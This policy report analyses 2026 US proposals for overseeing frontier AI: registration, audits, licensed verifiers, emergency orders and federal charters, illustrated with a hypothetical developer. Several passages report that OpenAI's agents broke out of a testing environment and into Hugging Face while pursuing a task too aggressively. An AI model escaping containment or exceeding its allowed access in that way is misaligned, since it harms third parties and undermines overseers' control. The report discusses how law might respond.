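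Blumenthal urged support for the bill again on September 30, at a hearing Hawley chaired on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that one witness, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. Such a requirement would have covered the Hugging Face case more directly than S. 2938. The Senate is not known to have voted on the bill by early December 2026.

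### Hawley's turn to liability

At the same hearing, Hawley focused on making companies pay for damage their agents cause. The next day, he and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as already introduced.

According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to people who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offenses.

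Hawley still supports prior testing but has added liability to it. In The Kansas City Star's *Josh Hawley’s solution to concerns about artificial intelligence* (2023), he repeated his preference for lawsuits over agencies, but less than three months later he joined Blumenthal in proposing an oversight body. In 2025 he introduced the testing bill and a product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, a day apart, according to Reason. His office still listed the testing bill among his AI legislation in June 2026, and he signed the letter asking for a vote two weeks before the hearing. At the hearing, MeriTalk reported, he said "no, no, no" to proposals that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law or let them help write the rules. He was rejecting a role for the companies, which is compatible with government testing. His emphasis has changed, though, and Blumenthal, rather than Hawley, promoted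 the testing bill at the hearing.

The liability bill could not replace testing. It deals with hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone design a pathogen, and it gives officials no general power to examine a model before release. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, warned at the hearing that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for people. The bill's references to recklessness and "reason to know" would partly avoid that problem, but prosecutors would still have to show what a developer knew or should have known about its agent.

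The testing bill could help prosecutors. If the Energy Department had told Larkspur in August that its model could break into hospital networks, Larkspur could hardly claim after an attack in October that it had no reason to know. Compulsory testing would also make it harder for a company to avoid liability by not looking too closely for dangerous abilities. However, prosecutors might have trouble using a classified report in open court, and neither bill is known to address that.

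## Registration joined to outside audits in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, almost ten months after Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. His main partner was Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would make the biggest AI developers register with the Commerce Department, publish safety plans and hire outside auditors, but they would not need a license to train or release a model. Registration would give the government a list of these developers, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not provide to the Energy Department for its testing.

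### The registration clause

The clause applies to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and exceeds one threshold for revenue and another for AI spending. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "without a current disclosure statement filed with the Under Secretary", who would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. The company would also pay a fee toward running the register.

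The duty would begin a year after enactment, and a company that became large later would get 90 days to file. Suppose the law has been in force for several years, and Larkspur already exceeds both financial thresholds when it starts training its first frontier model on March 1. It would have to file by May 30, so the government might not learn of the company from the register until a month before training ended. If Larkspur started a second run the following year, it would not have to report that run to the register, because the statement does not list models.

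Larkspur would have to renew its statement every year, or sooner if it sold a frontier model or if the information in the statement changed materially. The bill allows no grace period, so if an investor bought 6 percent of the privately held company on August 10, a new statement would probably be due that day.

The under secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed a statement, without their contact information. The bill is unclear on whether the list would include the companies' owners. The drafters probably meant the rest of the statement to be public, since they would not have needed to exclude contact information from a list of company names alone.

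A company that failed to file, filed false information or paid its fee late would owe $10,000 a day. If Larkspur never registered, it would owe about $940,000 by its planned release on September 1, a trivial sum for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. However, the clause is part of a longer section on transparency, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million a day for any violation of that section. Courts usually apply a specific penalty over a general one, so Larkspur could argue that it owed only the smaller amount. An injunction would worry the company more, since a judge might order it to stop work until it filed.

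Larkspur could end the violation quickly, because filing requires no approval. The under secretary would have no stated power to reject a complete statement or remove a company from the list. The Carnegie proposal of 2023 included de-registration as a penalty, which could have turned its register into a license. The FRONTIER Act would make that harder, because federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only under the act's section on emergency orders. If the under secretary removed Larkspur from the list over such a risk, Larkspur could have a court declare the action unenforceable.

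A slow agency could still cause trouble under the bill, because the duty to register would begin on a fixed date even if the under secretary had not yet decided the form of the statement or the size of the fee. Larkspur could then send the required facts in a letter. A court would be unlikely to punish Larkspur for the government's delay, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

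### How the register would support the other duties

The FRONTIER Act's register would record only who the companies are, unlike the registers in the Carnegie proposal and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Information about the companies' models and safety practices would come from other duties, most of which would be harder to enforce without a list of the companies subject to them.

| Duty | Who owes it | How the register would help |
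|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Officials would know whose websites to check |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers | Little help with companies too small to register |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Large developers | Officials could spot a missing audit, or an auditor with ties to an owner |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Officials could call a named person at a large developer |
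| Report on the risks of internal use, usually every three months | Large developers | Officials could spot a missing report |
| Hire a licensed verification organization | Very large developers | Officials could watch for companies that had grown into this group |
| Obey emergency orders | All frontier developers | Officials would know where to serve an order on a large developer |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways, or evaded control. The company would have to publish its framework and follow it.

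The yearly audit would check whether the developer had done so. The auditor would not need a license, but would need relevant experience and could not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer could pay for the audit, but payment could not depend on a favorable result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the under secretary and the attorney general.

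A company could pass this kind of audit by fully following a weak framework. To address this, the bill would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for all frameworks and would require the largest developers to have a second outside reviewer judge whether their framework was good enough.

Developers would publish the reports on new models on their own websites, in a machine-readable format. The government would therefore have the names of the large developers in one place, while the facts about their models would be spread across those websites. The bill does not assign anyone to combine them, though doing so would not take much work.

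The duty to report incidents would cover events inside a company as well as those involving released models. According to a press release from Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said on the day the bill was introduced that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors". She was almost certainly referring to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

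Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had 72 hours to report that break-in, starting when it had good reason to believe it had lost control of a frontier model. Using the model only internally would not have exempted the company. But the bill does not define loss of control, so OpenAI might have argued that agents pursuing a task too aggressively were still under its control. The register would have added almost nothing because officials already knew how to reach OpenAI, but it would be more useful for a similar incident at a company they had barely heard of.

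### A license for the verifier

The bill requires licenses only for "independent verification organizations," which would assess the very largest developers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its testing methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them. The under secretary could issue a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

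A very large developer would have to hire one of these organizations and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The organization would assess whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. It would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least once every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier finding. The under secretary could order extra assessments, for example after an incident.

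Suppose Larkspur has grown into this group, and on August 1 its verifier recommends stronger safeguards to keep the model from helping people design pathogens. Larkspur has until August 15 to tell the verifier what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, and Larkspur must send the opinion to the under secretary by August 31. Even if the opinion is negative, Larkspur can apparently still release the model on September 1, because the bill requires it to answer the recommendations but does not expressly require it to follow them.

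There are two possible exceptions. First, the under secretary would have to write rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow the government to make some fixes compulsory. But that phrase comes from a list of rules for verifiers, so a developer could argue that it creates no duty to change a model. Second, if Larkspur's own framework ruled out releasing a model that a verifier had found inadequate, the release would break Larkspur's duty to follow the framework, and it could owe up to $1 million a day. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise no more than the law requires.

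Licensing verifiers instead of developers also reverses the effect of agency inaction. If the agency licensed no verifiers, developers could continue without being assessed, because their duty to hire one begins a year after the agency first licenses a verifier with room for a client. A staff shortage in the under secretary's office would therefore weaken oversight without slowing any releases.

The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes this model of verification, welcomed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that moves faster than the law, and that a market of competing verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would do better. Competition could help because one verifier may find a better test and adopt it without waiting for the government to rewrite a regulation.

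The main objection is that the developer would choose its own verifier. A company might prefer one known to be lenient, and verifiers that depend on a few very large clients would have good reason to please them. Under the bill, however, a verifier could lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to put their doubts in writing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent.

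Verifiers would be less accountable than Freedman's phrase suggests. They would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent, unless a plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that their willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. A careless verifier might lose its license, but it would not have to compensate the victims. Without this immunity, though, few organizations might agree to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

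### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. These orders could cover training and internal use as well as release. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could act without a referral.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before making a full finding. Before issuing the provisional order, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. A provisional order served on Larkspur on September 3 would expire by October 18 at the latest. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons. That order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

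Larkspur could ask the department for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Larkspur could not ordinarily challenge a provisional order in court until a final one had replaced it. Anyone who violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, face up to ten years in prison. Like the power to prohibit releases in Romney's bill, an order could not recover weights that Larkspur had already published.

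Fathom wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close known gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent. In the pathogen example, Larkspur's verifier might be convinced that the safeguards are inadequate but unable to show that an attack is about to happen, in which case an emergency order would not be available. The under secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for all frameworks, but writing a regulation usually takes months. A power to order particular fixes would be quicker, but it would also bring the bill closer to licensing, because a company might have to satisfy an official before it could release a model.

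### From discussion draft to bill

The FRONTIER Act turned one part of a longer discussion draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft for comment on June 4, 2026, and it also covered research, cybersecurity and jobs (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

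The frontier-model provisions of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did not require developers to register. The registration requirement appears to have been new in the July bill, which set a deadline, a fee and a penalty for it.

The sponsors did not publicly explain the addition, but another change made a register more useful. The draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier to check both its compliance and the quality of its safeguards, so the government would have heard about each of these companies from a verifier. The bill requires licensed verifiers only for a smaller group of very large developers and an ordinary yearly audit for the rest. Officials could easily overlook a company subject only to the yearly audit if it hired no auditor and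 sent no report, and the register would make the omission easier to notice.

The sponsors made other duties stricter. They cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, added the emergency orders, and removed a provision that would have ended the rules after three years unless Congress renewed them. They also narrowed the draft's limits on state law, but those limits remained the most contested part of the bill.

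The bill omits at least one topic that the draft would have required each framework to cover: how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model would get around human oversight. Large developers would still report on internal risks every three months. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pressed for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

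### An office created by a definition

Critics have objected that the bill barely creates the office that would administer these requirements. The bill establishes the under secretary only in a definition, which says that the Secretary of Commerce shall appoint one. The president appoints the department's other under secretaries with the Senate's approval, and would have appointed the head of the safety office in Romney's bill the same way.

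The June draft made much more detailed arrangements. It gave most of this work to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing center for evaluating AI. It authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the center pay technical experts more than usual civil service rates. It also let the center charge verifiers and large developers fees to cover its costs. The bill does not mention the center and contains none of these provisions.

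Registration fees must cover the cost of running the register, but the new office's other functions, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and writing regulations, would have no funding source of their own. If Congress passed the bill without funding the office, the department could probably still keep a good list of developers, but it would have much more trouble finding people who could judge a verifier's testing methods.

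The office would also have only 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations, after inviting public comment on each. The Commerce Department took about ten months to propose its reporting rule under Biden's executive order and never finished it.

As far as is known, the sponsors have not publicly answered this objection. They could argue that, with such short deadlines, it helps that the Secretary could appoint someone in the first week without waiting for a Senate vote. But a quick appointment would not give the under secretary a staff. Senate confirmation is also usually required so that senators can question a nominee before the person takes office, and this nominee would have great influence over the whole industry.

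Critics have also noticed that the under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending but not lower them. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, only to decide whether an increase was justified. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes this power as a way to match the thresholds to "the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk".

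That goal could require raising or lowering the threshold. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer unusual, and raising it would spare them the paperwork. But more efficient algorithms could make a lower threshold necessary, as Altman told the Senate in 2023. If a model trained with half the threshold amount turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the under secretary could not bring its developer under the act.

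The restriction can be defended as a limit on executive power, since it stops an official from extending the law to small companies that Congress chose to leave out. Congress could still lower the thresholds itself. The draft would have made that somewhat easier by requiring the center's director to recommend updated definitions to Congress every year. The bill drops that duty, so the official best placed to notice the problem has no formal occasion to report it.

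### In committee, and the November revision

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day Obernolte introduced it, and to the Science Committee for the parts within that committee's jurisdiction. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce in September. Subramanyam had hoped for a markup that month, according to Kelley's report.

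Eleven other bills carrying most of the June draft cleared the Science Committee over the summer, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. On September 17, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the pieces could then go into a single bill for a vote in December. The committee is not known to have held a hearing or markup on the FRONTIER Act by early December.

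In November Trahan was revising the bill and was prepared to go ahead without its other main sponsor, Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

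Trahan needed a Republican partner less after the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Obernolte's support still mattered for a vote in December, while Republicans held the House.

Lau and colleagues do not mention the registration clause among the changes in Trahan's revision, so it is unclear whether registration stayed the same, grew or shrank. Since the new version would require more reports and audits, Trahan had little obvious reason to drop the list of companies that would owe them.

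## Proposals of late 2026 for early government access, court orders and charters

While the FRONTIER Act waited in committee, members of both parties proposed other ways for the government to learn about a model or stop it. Some wanted developers to hand models over before release, some wanted to involve the courts, and one wanted to require AI companies to have a federal charter. Fewer than half of these proposals were bills.

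| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | Bill |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim | Bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Bill, reportedly introduced in September |
| Duty of care for AI developers | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Private drafts |
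| Anthropic's proposal | None in Congress | Private draft |
| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal | Framework |
| Cantwell's six-part plan | Cantwell | Framework |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Framework, with a bill to follow |
| Amodei's "early outline" | None in Congress | Published by a company executive |

### Early access to models

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, on July 21, 2026. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, lists no cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Larkspur, the hypothetical company planning a September 1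 release, would have to provide access by August 11.

This would give the government better evidence than Romney's bill, which let developers run the official test themselves and submit the results. But the NSA could not stop the release. King & Spalding point out that a developer would not have to wait for the agency to finish testing, and that the bill has no process for resolving disputes over the results. The agency could only offer "voluntary security guidance". Sen. Warner's office (2026) said the bill sets up "a mandatory secure testing environment", but only access to the model is mandatory. Larkspur could release its model on September 1 even if the NSA had told it in August that the model could break into hospital networks.

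The hospitals might still be better off, because the bill would let operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers test how a new model affects their systems before its release, so they could repair some flaws in time. The NSA could also warn agencies that have their own powers. But the NSA could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, which foreign spies would badly want to steal.

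Warner's bill would also create a register, which would list models, whereas the FRONTIER Act's would list companies. NIST would have to set it up within 90 days of enactment, and developers would have to register each frontier model before release. They could contest the need to register, and could attest that they had submitted the model for testing. The bill specifies no other information that they must file.

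The register is the weakest part of the bill. Larkspur could wait until August 31 to register, almost three weeks after the NSA had received the model, so the filing would mainly inform the public and other agencies. The bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for failing to give the NSA access, but it sets no automatic penalty for failing to register. The attorney general would have to enforce the whole section and could perhaps ask a court to order Larkspur to register.

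The timetable also has a gap. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would decide how to test whether a model is capable enough to count as a frontier model, but it would not have to hold its first meeting until 120 days after enactment, a month after the register was due to open. Until the board decided how to test models, developers and officials could easily disagree about which ones belonged on the register.

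Warner's bill requires NIST to write rules for removing models from the register but does not specify the grounds for removal. Under the 2023 Carnegie proposal, removal would have made a model illegal to use. Warner's bill only requires a developer to register before release, so removing a model later would not clearly make it unlawful.

A developer that had not given the NSA access would have seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and then handing it over to the agency. A company that sells access could do this, but one that had published its weights could not. The fine would grow each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance, so a developer that handed over its model late might keep accruing fines until the agency replied.

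Warner later joined two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, in introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. The bill would reportedly create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Larkspur would have to provide access by July 18, less than three weeks after it finished training. The extra 24 days would give testers time to repeat a worrying result or bring in a specialist. They would also burden a company that releases new models every few months, especially if it had to submit each large update. The board could use its access to learn what a model can do, but it could not stop a release without a power to object.

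### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Senators John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had been working on AI legislation since November 2023, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312. The bill's text provides for transparency reports for "high-impact" AI systems. According to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill would also have established a certification regime for "critical-impact" systems, such as some of those used to run infrastructure or identify people from their faces. Companies would have certified their own compliance with Commerce Department standards. They would not have needed an official's approval to go ahead, so in that respect certification was closer to registration than to licensing.

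By September 2026 Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar were revising the bill with Ted Cruz, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Yet Cruz, as chairman of the Commerce Committee, had appeared to oppose this kind of regulation, which IAPP quoted him as calling "a wolf in sheep's clothing".

The revised bill was very different. Reuters reported on September 11 that it would cover only the most advanced models and give their developers a "duty of care", which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and to let the developer challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

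Four days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products. Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

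Under this plan the government would learn what it asked about, much as it would under Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. It would have no list of developers unless the senators added one, though that might not matter much at first, with only a handful of companies at the frontier. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a flexible duty would let the secretary ask about a danger that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law, but developers would not know in advance what they had to show.

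In September the senators were still discussing how to structure the power to block a release, which could work in two ways. If the secretary could issue an order that took effect immediately, Larkspur would have to keep its model off the market while it sued, unless a judge suspended the order. If the secretary first had to persuade a judge, Larkspur could release the model in the meantime, and the ruling would come too late if the weights had been published. In both cases Larkspur could release on schedule if the government did nothing, so neither version is a licensing requirement.

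Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. They left for the election recess without introducing one, and no bill from the talks is known to have appeared by early December. In November, Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

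### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic wrote a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, developers under the bill would have to check their models for serious dangers, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about major safety incidents. They would also have to make their safety plans public and publish reports on new models.

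The draft would register the outside evaluators that regularly review developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act has a similar deadline but would license the largest developers' verifiers. Registration could be much weaker than licensing. If the Commerce Department had to accept every evaluator that filed a complete form, a developer could choose an inexperienced or friendly one and still comply.

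The government could stop a model only if the model could foreseeably cause, in the near future, harm on roughly the scale of the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risks (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). According to Baker Botts, the harm would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control over the model. Only the Commerce Department could suspend the model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

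Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused harm on this scale. A judge might still have acted, because the test is what a model might do soon. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion in damage, but the department could have argued that the same agents might attack a power grid next, though it would have needed strong evidence to win. The department would probably lose a case over a model that had poor safeguards but showed no sign of an attack.

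On June 12, 2026, without a judge's approval, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Sen. Schiff's office, the department used a rarely invoked power and cited an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) identifies the measure as an export control and reports that the department lifted it at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

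The episode is a good argument for court review, because the government stopped two models without publicly giving evidence and then negotiated their return in private. It also shows why officials might resist requiring it, since an agency that has to prepare a court case cannot move as fast. Congress could meet both concerns by allowing a short emergency order that expires unless a judge extends it. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders expire in a similar way, but the Commerce Department, rather than a judge, decides whether to continue them.

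Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was harsher about Anthropic's draft. Common Dreams quoted him as saying the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported and that it did none of the "very nice sensible things" its chief executive later recommended. He did not believe Anthropic had written such a weak bill by accident.

### Federal charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, proposed the strictest form of licensing on October 1, 2026. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework without legal text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority would decide on charters for companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would decide on the rest.

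Before releasing a high-risk system, a chartered company would have to show in an isolated government testing facility that the system was safe, and then get federal approval. Ossoff had asked whether a license under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would belong to the company or the model, and the charter framework answers this by requiring permission for both. After release, government officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing the system, and federal safety inspectors could order the company to shut it down.

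Executives would have to certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Because nobody could operate without a charter, the list of charters would also serve as a register.

Jayapal modeled the system on the oversight of national banks. Lina Khan, a former Federal Trade Commission chair, endorsed it, comparing AI companies to banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. Graham and Welch had compared AI to nuclear power in 2023. The bank and nuclear comparisons fit the small companies better than the large ones. An office in the Treasury Department now charters national banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power plants. Both agencies apply published criteria, and a rejected applicant can usually ask a court to check whether the agency applied them properly.

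Approval by Congress would work more like the charter of the Second Bank of the United States, which Congress granted in 1816 for 20 years. Congress voted to renew it in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal, and the charter expired in 1836. If Larkspur were worth $2 billion, it would presumably need both chambers and the president to agree on a law in its favor. Opponents in the Senate could usually block that law with 41 votes, without giving a reason or showing that Larkspur had done anything unsafe. The default would therefore be much harsher than under an agency license. Companies would also have a strong reason to spend heavily on elections in the years before renewal.

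Many of the charter's conditions have little to do with dangerous models. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not take part in search or social media. It would have to recognize unions and give board seats to a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. It could not use copyrighted works without permission and payment. Jayapal wants to keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, which would address Booker's 2023 concern about concentrated corporate power. But Larkspur could then lose its right to operate because of its ownership structure, even if all its models had passed the government's tests.

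Small companies would not be exempt, but they would apply to a different authority. Altman's 2023 proposal would have exempted startups below a threshold. Jayapal's framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear whether a three-person firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model would need a charter.

### Federal standards that states could exceed

On September 16, 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders about what an AI law should contain. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups ask for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal use and release. They also want Congress to let states pass stricter laws. They do not ask for a register or a license.

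Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7 that takes much the same approach. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would set standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would verify that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released such a model. If a bill required the auditor's approval for release, the auditor would have much of the power of a licensing agency. Larkspur could be ready on September 1 and still have to wait for its auditor to finish. It might be able to hire a faster auditor, but it could then also look for a more lenient one.

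Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19. The act is unrelated to a bill of the same short name that Warner announced in July, which Capitol Releases describes as addressing AI-generated sexual images.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes legislation that would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Maloy said the legislation would have outsiders check the companies' work. The government could use an emergency power to stop a model that posed a "serious and immediate danger", but the sponsors did not mention a general requirement for approval before release. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could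 add stronger protections.

The sponsors did not list registration among the duties when they announced the outline. The bill may still require it, since an announcement can easily leave out a filing requirement and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text. They would have good reason to include it, because a register would help officials notice missing safety frameworks, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

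### Shutdowns, a ban and waiting periods

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or shut them down, which could include cutting off users, WLRN reported. This duty differs from a requirement to get permission before starting a model.

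Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, and Common Dreams reported that they introduced it later that month. The bill would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate people, so no filing or test result would make such a system lawful. It would also pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place.

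Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected a ban in the outline he published on November 30, but asked for much more than his company's October draft had. According to Common Dreams, developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models that independent testing showed to be unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If Larkspur's wait began at the end of June, it could not use its new model for that work until late August at the earliest, even if it never released the model. None of the Senate proposals of 2023 and 2024 had a comparable restriction on internal use.

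Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the waiting periods were too short to keep AI progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to judging models one at a time, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They warned that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any review that ends in an approval, but a smaller one for a waiting period, which slows development without requiring anyone to declare the model safe.

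## Which developers and models would have been covered

Drafters tried to define coverage by example models, computing power, cost, dangerous abilities and company size, but each test would have missed some worrying models. In 2023, a company would have compared its model with GPT-4 to decide whether it had to register. By 2026, it might also have had to check its financial accounts.

### From examples to figures

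AGORA's copy of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework gives only GPT-4 and facial recognition as examples of what it would cover, so the developer of a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not have known whether to register.

The April 2024 proposal from Romney's group, as outlined by Senator Jack Reed's office, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure taken from Biden's executive order. A model also had to be general-purpose or intended for work in one of four dangerous fields. Romney's bill kept both conditions and added a third, that American users have access to the model.

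Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill uses only the compute figure. That makes it easier to apply, but it would cover a huge model built purely to forecast the weather, which Romney's bill would have excluded.

The 2026 bills use different criteria for coverage. The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and adds financial thresholds for companies. The *AI Kill Switch Act* from Lieu and Moran (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) measures training by its cost. Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) bases its definition on whether a model is good at dangerous tasks and includes no number.

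| Text | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who may change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated general-purpose" (example: GPT-4), or used in high-risk situations (example: facial recognition) | None | Not stated |
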